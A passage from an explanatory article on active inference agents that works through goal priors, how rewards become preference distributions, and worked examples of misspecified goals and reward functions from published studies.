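# Learning an agent's goal from reward instead of writing it by hand

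## How a planning agent holds a goal as a probability distribution

A planning agent is a computer program or robot that predicts the results of several possible sequences of actions, then chooses among them by how well the predicted results meet its goal. A chess program that searches ahead is a planning agent, and so is a robot arm that simulates a reach before it moves. To make this comparison, the agent needs its goal in a form it can compute with. A designer can write the goal by hand, or the agent can learn it, usually from rewards, which are numbers it receives as feedback. Learning spares the designer from spelling out everything that matters, but the learned goal may differ from the one the designer intended, and the difference may not show until the agent meets a new situation.

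In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time. Active inference instead represents the goal as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes the agent should bring about. This distribution is the agent's goal prior, also called a prior preference or a preference distribution. Karl Friston proposed active inference in computational neuroscience as an account of how brains perceive and act. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) surveys its spread into robot control and planning.

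### A robot and a charging plate

For example, suppose a wheeled robot should end each shift docked on a charging plate. In training, the plate is always in the north corner of the room. The robot has a camera, a rough estimate of its own position, and a sensor that detects charging current.

To plan, the robot needs a world model, a model of how its actions change what it will observe. Researchers usually formalize this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot cannot directly see the state of the world, such as the true positions of the robot and the plate. Each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The world model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action, and the probability of each observation, given the state. An expert can design the model, as Lanillos and colleagues note, or the agent can learn it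 by interacting with the world.

To plan, the agent uses its model to predict the states and observations that would follow a candidate sequence of actions, up to some planning horizon. It scores the prediction against the goal, then repeats the process for other candidates. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the horizon. With four possible moves and a horizon of ten steps, there are over a million sequences, so practical agents sample or prune them. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) searches for good sequences at every time step, carries out only the first action of the best one, and then plans again.

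The reward signal is separate from the goal distribution. For the docking robot, it might be 1 when the sensor registers charging current and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 is meant to indicate that the robot has docked, but an electrical fault could also produce it.

### What a goal prior looks like

Roboticists usually give a robot a target point or a set of acceptable end states. Conkey and Hermans (2020) point out in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* that both are special cases of a probability distribution. A single target position becomes a Dirac delta, with all its probability at one point, and "anywhere on this table" becomes a uniform distribution over the tabletop. A Gaussian suits a goal whose location the robot knows only roughly. In one of their experiments, a robot intercepts a moving target by planning towards a Gaussian that it updates with each new sighting.

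In *JAXbounce* (2026), a Pong-like benchmark for active inference agents, the goal prior is just a Gaussian centred at 1 over the single observation channel that signals a collision. The variance $\sigma^2$ sets the penalty for missing that target. Up to a constant, the penalty for a reading $o$ is $(o-1)^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A reading of 0.5 therefore has a penalty of 0.125 nats when the variance is 1, and 12.5 nats when it is 0.01. The target is the same in both cases, but the agent behaves very differently when other considerations compete with it.

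A goal prior describes the outcomes an agent should reach, whereas a prior in Bayesian statistics is a belief held before the evidence comes in. Some older active inference papers conflated the outcomes an agent prefers with the outcomes its model makes likely. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, separates them into a target distribution over what the agent should reach and a forecast distribution over what it predicts. A robot with an almost flat battery on the far side of the room can be nearly certain it will fail to reach its dock while its goal prior still assigns a probability of 0.9 to docking.

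Champion and colleagues also show that a designer cannot always choose preferences over observations freely. Their target distribution uses the world model's probabilities for each observation given the state. If observations don't fully reveal the state, only some preferences over observations are consistent with those probabilities. Suppose the robot's current sensor gives a positive reading 95% of the time when the robot is on the plate and 5% of the time when it is not. Whatever mixture of states the robot aims for, the probability of a positive reading then lies between 0.05 and 0.95. A goal prior that puts 0.99 on positive readings therefore corresponds to no target distribution over states.

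### From utilities to probabilities

Designers tend to think in scores, and the softmax function turns scores into a distribution. Give each outcome $o$ a utility $U(o)$. The goal prior is then

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{U(o')}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between utilities. Raising an outcome's utility by one nat multiplies its probability, relative to the others, by $e$, about 2.72.

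*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses this conversion for an agent in FrozenLake, a small grid world with a goal square to reach and a hole to avoid. The rewarding outcome gets +4 nats and the unrewarding one −4, so under the goal prior, reaching the goal is $e^8$, or about 2,981, times as probable as falling into the hole. If a neutral outcome has utility 0, the softmax puts 98.2% on the goal, 1.8% on the neutral outcome and 0.03% on the hole.

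The same step turns rewards into a goal prior. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describe the prior as proportional to exponentiated reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) includes a scale factor $\beta$, so the prior is $C(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}$ for a state $s$ with reward $R(s)$. A small $\beta$ makes the prior nearly flat, and a large one concentrates it on the states with the highest reward.

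A reward function determines a goal prior only once someone picks $\beta$. If the only outcomes are docking, with a reward of 1, and not docking, with a reward of 0, then $\beta = 1$ gives docking a probability of 0.73, and reaching 0.9 takes a $\beta$ of about 2.2. With $\beta$ held fixed, multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes the goal prior, although in reinforcement learning it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

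### Scoring a plan

Let $Q(o \mid \pi)$ be the probability that the world model gives to outcome $o$ under plan $\pi$. The extrinsic term, the goal-seeking part of a plan's score, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big] = \sum_o Q(o \mid \pi)\,\ln\frac{Q(o \mid \pi)}{C(o)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and lower is better. It is asymmetric, in that it increases a lot when the plan makes likely an outcome that is rare under the goal prior, but only a little when the plan never produces an outcome that the goal prior allows.

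Say the docking robot's goal prior puts 0.9 on success and 0.1 on failure. A plan with a predicted 0.8 probability of success has a divergence from this prior of $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or 0.044 nats. At a predicted probability of 0.3, the divergence rises to 1.03 nats. A plan that is certain to succeed has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats. Lower divergence is better, so on the extrinsic term alone the robot prefers the plan with a 0.8 chance of success to the certain one.

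There is more to the score than this. Active inference agents minimise expected free energy, which adds an intrinsic, information-seeking part:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \text{novelty}.$$

Risk is the usual name for the divergence, though some authors compute it over states instead of observations. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe, given the state it is in. It counts against plans that take the robot where its sensors are uninformative, such as an unlit stretch of floor. Novelty, which counts in a plan's favour, is how much the agent expects to learn about its own world model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) splits novelty into learning how states produce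 observations and learning how actions change states. For example, a plan to cross the carpet for the first time has novelty because the robot can learn how far its wheels slip there.

Many papers arrange the total differently. They subtract both the expected log preference, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln C(o)]$, and the information that observations are expected to give about the state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that the two arrangements are equal when the world model is held fixed. In the literature, "extrinsic value" often means the expected log preference alone, which is highest for a plan that is certain to succeed.

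In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) proposed an alternative objective, the free energy of the expected future. It keeps the information-gain term of expected free energy but replaces the expected log preference with a divergence. In effect, it is expected free energy without the ambiguity term, so minimising it does not penalise plans that lead to unpredictable observations.

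The agent commonly turns these scores into choices by giving each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-G}$. If the extrinsic term were the whole of $G$, the docking robot would give a probability of 41% to the plan that always succeeds, 43% to the plan that succeeds four times in five, and 16% to the plan that mostly fails, so its goal prior would barely separate the first two.

### Matching a distribution is not maximising reward

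The source of the odd ranking is an entropy term inside the divergence. When the agent knows how the world works and observes its state fully, Da Costa and colleagues show, expected free energy is exactly the divergence, and it equals expected surprise minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Surprise here means minus the log of the probability that the goal prior gives to an outcome. Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is. In nats, rounded:

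| Plan | Expected surprise | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docks with probability 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| Docks with probability 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Certain to dock | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

The certain plan has much lower expected surprise. The unreliable plan scores better overall only because the formula gives it a half-nat advantage for having an uncertain outcome.

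Expected free energy, the full score, keeps that half-nat reduction only when an observation will resolve the uncertainty. If the robot does not know whether it will end up on the plate but will see when it arrives, ambiguity is zero and the reduction remains. If the plan instead leads to a perfectly predictable state in which the success reading is random, positive 80% of the time, the ambiguity term adds the half nat back. The total rises to 0.545, and the certain plan scores better.

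Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, describe the contrast in general terms. An evidence objective maximises the expected log probability of outcomes under the goal prior, while a divergence objective makes the predicted distribution match the goal prior. They tested both on a goal prior with two peaks, the sum of Gaussians centred at 1 and 4. The predicted distribution collapsed into a spike at the higher peak under the evidence objective, but reproduced both peaks almost exactly under the divergence objective.

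People sometimes behave like matchers. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, experimental subjects often choose the worse option on about a tenth of trials. Matching like this pays off on 82% of trials, compared with 90% for always choosing the better option. Millidge and colleagues suggest that this habit, which looks irrational in a fixed task, may be useful in a changing environment because it keeps the subject exploring. This is a reasonable defence of matching in an animal that has to learn which options pay off, but a poor one for a docking robot that skips its charge. A designer who writes 0.9 to mean "docking is very important" has actually set a target of docking 90% of the time.

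The conflict shrinks as the goal prior sharpens. In the docking example, the certain plan starts to beat the 80% plan once the prior puts more than about 0.924 on success. With odds like FrozenLake's 2,981 to 1, an agent that could match its prior perfectly would fail about once in 3,000 attempts. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, every plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward, and that among equally rewarding plans the agent takes those that keep the most options open.

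Even then, the planning method can keep the agent from maximizing reward. The standard active inference scheme rates a first action by adding up the exponentiated scores of all the sequences that begin with it, including continuations that the agent would never choose when the time came. With a planning horizon of one step, there are no continuations, and the choice is optimal for reward in the sharp limit, but over longer horizons it may not be. A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, in which the agent assumes that it will also choose well later, restores optimality for any finite horizon. Da Costa and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the world's dynamics and the reward function, so their theorems don't establish whether a learned goal is the right one.

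### Where the goal comes from

The intended objective is what the designer or user wants the robot to achieve. For the docking robot, this is to end its shift charging on the plate, wherever the plate is. The intended objective is the standard for judging the robot, even if nobody has written it down correctly.

The reward signal is the 1 or 0 from the current sensor. Torresan and colleagues observe that active inference work on standard reinforcement learning tasks commonly treats this signal as the observation the agent should seek. Each of the agent's observations then becomes a pair, an ordinary observation and a reward. Tschantz and colleagues do this, and their extrinsic term compares the rewards an agent expects with the rewards it prefers. Sajid and colleagues hold as a general principle that reward is one more observation, and that how much an agent prefers it is a fact about the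 agent, not the environment. Treating reward as an observation is convenient, but a prior that puts 0.9 on "the reward reads 1" is a different goal from a prior that puts 0.9 on "the robot is on the plate".

A given prior is a goal prior that the designer writes. The designer might assign a probability of 0.99 to states in which the robot's contacts touch the plate. A designer who has only seen the plate in the north corner might instead enter that corner's coordinates, which would make the goal clear but wrong.

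A learned prior instead comes from data, which can be rewards, demonstrations or the agent's own experience. The term also covers functions that serve the same purpose as a goal prior but aren't distributions, such as a learned score for how useful an observation is for gaining later reward. The docking robot might start with no preference among places and shift probability towards the observations that preceded a reward of 1. After a few hundred training runs, its goal prior would give high probability to the right outcomes in every situation it has met.

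But two different priors fit this record, one that puts its probability on the robot being on the plate and one that puts it on the robot being in the north corner. As long as the plate stays in that corner, the robot is on the plate exactly when it is in the corner, so every reward in the training data supports both priors equally, and the planner picks the same route under either. Their predictions differ only when somebody moves the plate.

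## Writing the goal by hand, and the cases where this cannot be done

A designer who knows that the plate can move won't enter the north corner's coordinates, but still has several choices to make. The preferences can apply to states or to observations, favor one target or many, stay fixed or change from step to step, and be weak or strong. Torresan and colleagues point out that active inference researchers have given these choices very little attention, and they ran one of the few experiments that compare some of the options directly.

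### States or observations

Anyone who knows the robot's sensors can easily write a prior over observations, such as a positive reading from the current sensor. With a prior over states, the robot has to infer whether it is on the plate from the current, the camera and its position estimate. Suppose a short circuit makes the current sensor read positive while the camera shows the plate two metres away. A robot with the observation prior already has the reading it was aiming for, whereas one with the state prior and a world model that allows for sensor faults will probably keep driving.

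To write a state prior, the designer must be able to pick out the right states. This is easy in a hand-built grid world, where "square 9" is one of the model's states. But a neural network that learns its world model from camera images typically represents each state as a long list of numbers, and no single number stands for "on the plate". Torresan and colleagues leave the trade-offs between preferences over states and preferences over observations to future work. Their agents could see exactly which square they were on, so the two kinds of preference were equivalent in that experiment.

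### Sharp or spread out, fixed or changing

The experiment varied how concentrated the prior is and whether it changes over time. Each agent starts in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid without obstacles and should reach the bottom right corner. It has to learn what its four moves do. An episode lasts five time steps, which allows four moves and therefore $4^4 = 256$ plans. Only six of them reach the goal, those with two moves down and two to the right, in any order.

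A "hard" prior puts nearly all its probability on one square, while a "soft" prior spreads it among squares according to their distance from the target. Torresan and colleagues gave some agents a single prior, centred on the final corner, for every time step. They gave other agents a different prior for each step, centred on the next square along a route the designer had picked, and called this goal shaping. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes.

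| Goal prior | How often agents reached the corner |
|---|---|
| Sharp, new target at each step | Every agent, every episode, from episode 8 |
| Spread out, new target at each step | Nearly always after about episode 17, with lapses |
| Spread out, same target throughout | About 75% of episodes |
| Sharp, same target throughout | About 71% of episodes |

The paper reports that agents with the two fixed priors spent 15% and 14.2% of all time steps on the goal square. Reaching the square takes four moves, so an agent can be there for at most one step in five, or 20% of the time. Dividing the paper's figures by this maximum gives the 75% and 71% in the table. A four-point gap between groups of ten agents is weak evidence that spread-out priors are better.

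The large difference is between the fixed priors and the ones that change. It comes from the same advantage for uncertain outcomes that favoured the unreliable docking plan. Suppose a sharp, fixed prior puts 0.99 on the goal corner and divides the rest equally among the other eight squares. A plan the agent knows will work still takes it through three other squares first. A confident prediction of any of those squares diverges from the prior by 6.7 nats, so the plan's total risk over four moves is 20.1 nats. For a plan the agent has hardly ever tried, the extreme case is that it has no idea where the plan leads and predicts all nine squares with equal probability. The risk is then 3.7 nats per move, or 15.0 in total. On risk alone, the agent rates the unknown plan above the one that works.

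Torresan and colleagues saw this pattern in their fixed-prior agents, where some failing plans that the agents had rarely tried had lower risk than the successful ones. Giving each step its own sharp target removes the problem, because the successful plan then matches the prior at every step. In the example, its total risk falls to 0.04 nats.

Fixed-prior agents still succeeded most of the time, partly because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than following the single most probable plan. "Right" and "down" usually had the highest totals. Occasionally a wrong move had a slightly higher total, and success rates dipped, most sharply around episode 50.

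Through those mistakes, the fixed-prior agents eventually found all six routes and learned more accurately what each move does from each square. The agents with sharp intermediate targets settled on one route and learned much less about the rest of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the fixed-prior agents might therefore cope better with a blocked path, but they didn't test this. Waypoints would probably work well for the docking robot in a warehouse aisle that never changes, but badly in an office where people move the chairs.

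Kouw, in *Effects of dynamic goal prior specification on grid-world agent trajectories*, tested four properties of a goal prior, called "laziness", "vagueness", "indifference" and "dynamicity". Laziness and vagueness had a large effect on the agent's behaviour, and indifference and dynamicity only a small one. The names suggest that vagueness is how spread out the prior is and dynamicity is how much it changes over time. If so, this is nearly the reverse of what happened in the 3×3 grid. The two findings can both be right, because the changing priors in the 3×3 grid gave the agent a complete solution that the fixed priors lacked, and a prior can change over time without marking any route. A designer therefore can't assume that either result carries over to a new task.

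### How strong to make the preference

The strength of a preference matters because the agent weighs its goal against the value of information. Let $p$ be the probability that the goal prior gives to docking. A plan that is certain to miss the dock then has a higher risk than a plan that is certain to reach it, by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\ \text{nats}.$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 nats, which is the information gained by finding out which of nine equally likely possibilities is true. If the robot expects to learn more than that about its own wheels from a detour across the carpet, and the plans are otherwise equal, it takes the detour and misses the dock. At $p = 0.99$, the detour would have to distinguish among more than 99 equally likely possibilities.

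Converting rewards of 1 and 0 with $\beta = 1$ gives a difference of only one nat, so the robot would give up docking to settle a question with three equally likely answers. That may be acceptable early in training, when the robot has a lot to learn, but it's a poor setting when the battery is nearly flat.

### Written goals that leave something out

A written goal can fail because of what it leaves out, even if everything it includes is right. The FrozenLake study is a clear example. Its agents know which two squares of a 3×3 grid hold the goal and the hole, but at first they don't know which is which. An episode ends when the agent enters either square, or after 15 moves. The researchers gave active inference agents several sets of preferences and ran 100 agents for 100 episodes with each set.

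| What the agent has preferences about | Episodes that reach the goal | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 8.7 |
| Avoiding the hole | 0% | 15 |
| Reaching the goal | 99.5% | 3.1 |
| Reaching the goal and avoiding the hole | 99.5% | 3.0 |

With only a penalty for the hole, the agents never reached the goal. Under that prior, the goal square is worth no more than plain ice, and either of the two special squares might be the hole, so the best plan is to avoid both until time runs out. The agents with no preferences reached the goal 44% of the time, because they explored and ended up in one square or the other. Adding the correct information that the hole is bad therefore reduced success to zero. Two kinds of reinforcement learning agent, given the same penalty as a reward, also used all 15 moves and scored zero.

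Penalties work when the agent also has a goal to reach. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) describes agents that prefer a particular endpoint and heavily penalize states that are off limits. The table shows that adding a penalty to a preference for the goal does no harm.

Published reward functions contain the opposite mistake, a penalty for failure that is too small. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Practically anyone would prefer the parked car. But if the reward is 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that drives four stretches and then crashes earns 3, while the parked car earns 0. Knox and his co-authors checked nine reward functions from papers on autonomous driving, and seven of them gave the car that crashed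 a higher total.

The relative sizes of the rewards also matter, not just the order of outcomes. Knox's example ranks the outcomes correctly, with 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Yet a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 4, which is better than staying parked, and the agent would accept any crash risk below one in six. A goal prior has the same problem, since the ratios between its probabilities determine which gambles are worth taking.

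Many reward functions also include hints about how to do the task, a practice called reward shaping. In a grid world where the agent should reach a goal quickly, giving it −1 per move until it arrives makes the total equal to minus the time taken, which is what the designer cares about. If the designer instead hints at the route by giving +1 for every move towards the goal, and future rewards count as much as immediate ones, the agent can step away and back for ever, earning a point on every return without ever arriving. Knox advises specifying how to measure outcomes and leaving out how to achieve them. Intermediate targets in a goal prior also specify how to do the task. An agent with one target per time step can't accumulate points by going back and forth, but it is tied to the designer's route even if a better one exists.

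### How well experts write rewards

These errors are common among people who know the field. For the 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward function in one-hour sessions. The reward function was for an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

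The participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct answer followed directly from the task description: 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 whenever it is. All the available learning algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of participants still added shaping. The researchers computed the best possible behaviour under each final reward function and found that 16 of the 30 (53%) failed to encode the task in every layout of food and water.

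One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Each number is plausible as a grade for a single moment, but over 200 steps the agent earns the most by standing at the water and drinking indefinitely, collecting 0.3 each time. Booth and colleagues identify this kind of grading as the main cause of invalid reward functions. About 83% of the experts graded states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

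Experts also tended to discard good reward functions. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had tried a version that performed much better with one of three standard learning algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward function that scored about 138,000 under one algorithm and submitted another that scored about 1,000 under the same algorithm. The experts were judging each reward function by how well one particular learner did with it, but other learners may not do as well with the same function. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, changing the learning rate or the discount factor (how much less a later reward counts) changed the ranking almost completely.

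People normally design reward functions by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest one this way.

Later work has tried to give designers better feedback. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for how closely a proposed reward function agrees with a person's preferences among sample runs. In an 11-person study, also in Hungry Thirsty, people with access to the score selected a working reward function 41% more often and reported a workload lower by a factor of 1.5. However, they were choosing among reward functions, which is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) then studied the score as an aid to people tuning rewards by hand in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It also turned the score into a training objective, so that a program, rather than a person,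 can fit the reward function to the preferences.

### Goals compared with rewards for non-experts

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that ordinary users should specify goals rather than rewards, because people plan in terms of goals and subgoals and should find these much easier to specify. An experiment that Sreedharan took part in a year later led to a different conclusion.

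For *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited 30 people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Half of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward function by filling in scores for combinations of facts and actions. The researchers then checked whether each goal and each reward function would produce the behaviour in the video.

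Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. The most common error was to include facts that were true only partway through the task, because participants were describing a sequence of events when the form accepted only a final state. For example, they would tick "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down before the end, which makes the goal impossible to achieve.

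Rani and colleagues then repeated the study with five new people and animations that showed when a fact stopped being true. The share of correct answers rose to 73% for goals and 67% for rewards. In another version, 15 people assigned scores to facts alone, without actions, and 67% were correct with each method. A good deal of the original gap therefore came from the presentation, and neither method was clearly more accurate. But writing a reward function took participants 1.8 times as long as writing a goal and felt more demanding, at 12.7 on a 20-point scale compared with 9.4.

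The scenarios were simple, with six or seven facts each and no randomness. The participants could also see the desired behaviour on video. The experiment therefore measured how well people can translate a known behaviour into a specification, and left out the harder part of deciding what they want.

The suitcase error can also occur with goal priors, because a fixed prior cannot express "first hold the suitcase, then put it down". A prior that changes from step to step can express this sequence. If users think in sequences, letting them enter one may capture more of what they mean, but it also fixes the agent's route.

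### Users who misjudge what the agent will do

Even a user who fills in the form perfectly can get an unwelcome result if they misunderstand the agent. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, the owner of a household robot asks it for a cup of tea. The cupboard has stale leaves at the bottom and good ones at the top. The owner expects the robot to fetch a ladder and take the good leaves, so they don't think to mention quality. But the robot can't climb ladders. It finds the shortest plan that ends with tea, which uses the stale leaves.

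By their definition, a stated goal is misaligned when the robot has at least one plan that achieves it but not what the user wants. Misalignment therefore depends on the robot's abilities as much as on the wording of the goal. "Make tea" would have been a good instruction if the kitchen had only good leaves.

Asking the user whether they have left anything out won't help much, because they left it out based on their beliefs about the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a way to use those beliefs. The robot asks the user for a complete plan, including the ladder, and simulates it in the world as the user imagines it. The final state of that simulation contains everything the user wants, along with things they don't care about, such as where the ladder ends up. The robot then asks about individual facts until it knows enough to make its own plan. This method requires a fairly accurate model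 of the user's beliefs.

### When writing the goal is infeasible

In the failures so far, somebody could have written a better goal. In other situations, more care will not produce a complete one.

Preferences that change over time are the least clear-cut case. If the designer knows when they will change, a different prior for each period is enough. Writing the goal by hand becomes difficult when the changes depend on people and circumstances that the designer can't foresee. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* mentions driving style and adherence to etiquette as things a reward function may have to capture. A passenger who enjoys brisk driving when alone may want a gentle ride with a sleeping child in the back, and no designer could list all such occasions in advance.

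A hand-written goal can still work when the world changes but the preference does not. In one version of the FrozenLake experiment, the goal and the hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes. The active inference agents kept the same written prior and still scored 98.9 out of 100 on average, recovering from each swap after a single episode. Their prior was on the rewarding outcome, and their world model already included both layouts, so they only had to work out which layout they were in. Similarly, a docking robot whose plate moves every week can keep the same goal, but it needs an up-to-date estimate of where the plate is.

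Sometimes a designer's only description of the desired outcome is an image, such as a photograph of a robot arm in the right position. The designer cannot write a probability for every possible camera image, so the obvious shortcut is to use the image as the target and score each predicted image by how closely its pixels match the photograph's.

*Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) shows why pixel matching fails. In a simulated task where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target sphere with its tip, most of each image is background, so an arm in a completely different pose scored 0.98, compared with 1.00 for a perfect match. Agents that planned with pixel matching failed in every run. A state close to the goal can also score low. When the goal is behind a door, the view of the closed door looks nothing like the goal, even though the agent only has to open the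 door.

Their solution is to learn the comparison by training a neural network to tell which images belong with which of the agent's internal states. The agent then plans towards states that belong with the goal image. Agents with this learned comparison solved the arm task, as well as a version with moving video backgrounds in which the goal image kept the original plain blue background. The designer supplies an example and the network learns what counts as similar, so the result is partly a learned prior. The network can also learn the wrong notion of similarity. In a grid world with the goal in one corner, it gave high scores to all four corners, though the correct one scored highest. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the desired outcome may settle for whichever familiar state resembles it most.

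An unknown route is a different obstacle, because the designer can still write down the destination, but not the list of intermediate targets that worked so well in the 3×3 grid. The agent then has to learn or compute which earlier states are worth reaching. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), the agent starts with a preference that gives no hint about the target before the last transition, and infers preferences for earlier steps from its own world model. The resulting behaviour was optimal, but only for agents whose world model had learned to represent the environment properly. The agents in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* likewise start from an endpoint, and add to each plan's expected free energy a penalty that steers them towards it.

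Missing domain knowledge is harder to work around, because the right numbers can depend on facts that the designer doesn't have. One expert in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward function that was valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners but invalid when they were in opposite ones. With a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, an agent completes a three-step walk without becoming thirsty 73% of the time, but a nine-step walk only 39% of the time. The expert had given half a point per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and when the walk was longer, this was enough to keep the agent at the water. To choose safe values for such hints, the designer would have had to work out how the distances and the thirst rate interact. In mountain car, a standard test, the engine is so weak that the car must back away from a hill before it can climb it. A handwritten prior that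 favours positions nearer the summit would discourage this necessary first move, but a prior learned from reward can come to favour it.

Finally, some users know a good result when they see it but can't describe it. Mechergui and Sreedharan observe that someone ordering tea would never think to say that it should contain water, and a good cup of tea involves too many such facts to list. Their method and many others assume that people can recognise an acceptable outcome when they see one. Rani and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. The other half of their participants read a finished specification and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. Over 90% of their answers were correct, compared with fewer than half of the specifications that people wrote from scratch in the main study. This is only suggestive, because choosing among three videos is much easier than writing,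 and guessing would be right a third of the time. Where recognition is reliable, an agent can learn the goal from users' ratings of what it has done.

### Deciding whether to write it

Before settling on a written goal, a designer can work through four questions.

1. Can you say, before the agent has done anything, which states or sensor readings count as success? If you would only know by looking, or all you have is a picture, at least part of the goal has to be learned.
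2. Would your description still be right if you moved the plate, changed the user or ran the robot next year? If only the facts have changed, update the world model. If what people want has changed in ways you can't predict, a fixed prior will go out of date.
3. Does it rank a success above doing nothing, and doing nothing above a disaster? Add up the scores for one example of each, over the full length of a run, and check how much risk of disaster the agent would accept for a chance of success.
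4. Is the route the only thing you don't know? Then write the destination, and let the agent find or learn the way.

A goal that passes the first three is usually worth writing by hand, because anyone can then read and correct it. If a goal fails the first or second, the designer needs evidence of what people want, and reward is the most common source.

Learning from reward still requires someone to decide what earns a 1 and what earns a 0, and the experts in Hungry Thirsty got that decision wrong. But it can be an easier decision than writing the goal by hand. An engineer who can't list every place where the plate might be can still connect a current sensor and give the robot a 1 whenever charging current flows. The robot will then learn its goal from whatever makes the sensor read positive.

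## Learning the goal from reward, step by step

The docking robot can use the ones and zeros from its current sensor in two ways. It can keep a fixed preference for a reading of 1 and learn where in the world that reading occurs, so that only the world model changes. Or it can learn a score for every observation, high for those that tend to lead to reward, and plan towards high scores. The score then replaces the goal prior, so the goal changes as the robot learns.

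### Inferring where the reward is

The FrozenLake agents of Sajid and colleagues, which recovered from each swap of the goal and the hole after one episode, use reward in the first way. Reinforcement learning agents on the same grid took much longer. These are average scores out of 100, from 200 trials of 500 episodes each:

| Agent | Goal stays put | Goal and hole swap five times |
|---|---|---|
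| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random moves that fade out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

Q-learning stores an estimate of the reward that will follow each move from each square. The Bayesian agent instead keeps a probability distribution over how moves work and where the rewards are, and plans with samples from it.

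The active inference score is almost exactly what losing one episode per swap would give. With a fixed goal, a score of 99.88 amounts to losing 0.6 of an episode in 500, roughly the expected loss from a coin-flip guess at the start. Losing five more episodes, one for each swap, would lower the score to 98.88.

The Bayesian agent lost the equivalent of 178 episodes because new evidence had to outweigh all the evidence it had already counted. It tallies evidence for and against each reward location, starting from 1 and 1. If it has found the goal on square 6 in 20 episodes, the tally there is 21 to 1, and it needs 20 contrary episodes just to make the evidence even. After the first swap, its score fell to zero and stayed low for about 40 episodes. It generally took longer to recover from later swaps because the tallies had grown.

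The active inference agent had no earlier evidence to outweigh, because its model already listed both layouts. After a single fall into a hole where it expected the goal, it could identify which layout it was in. The Bayesian agent had no variable for the layout. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with explicit beliefs about layouts might do just as well. I therefore think the 34-point gap mostly reflects the benefit of telling an agent in advance where the goal can be, and is only weak evidence for active inference over reinforcement learning.

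The list of layouts also limits what the agent can learn. If somebody moved the goal to the middle square, neither layout would match what the agent saw. A docking robot built this way could cope with a plate that moves among six known bays, but not with a plate in a bay that nobody had listed.

### Learning a utility model

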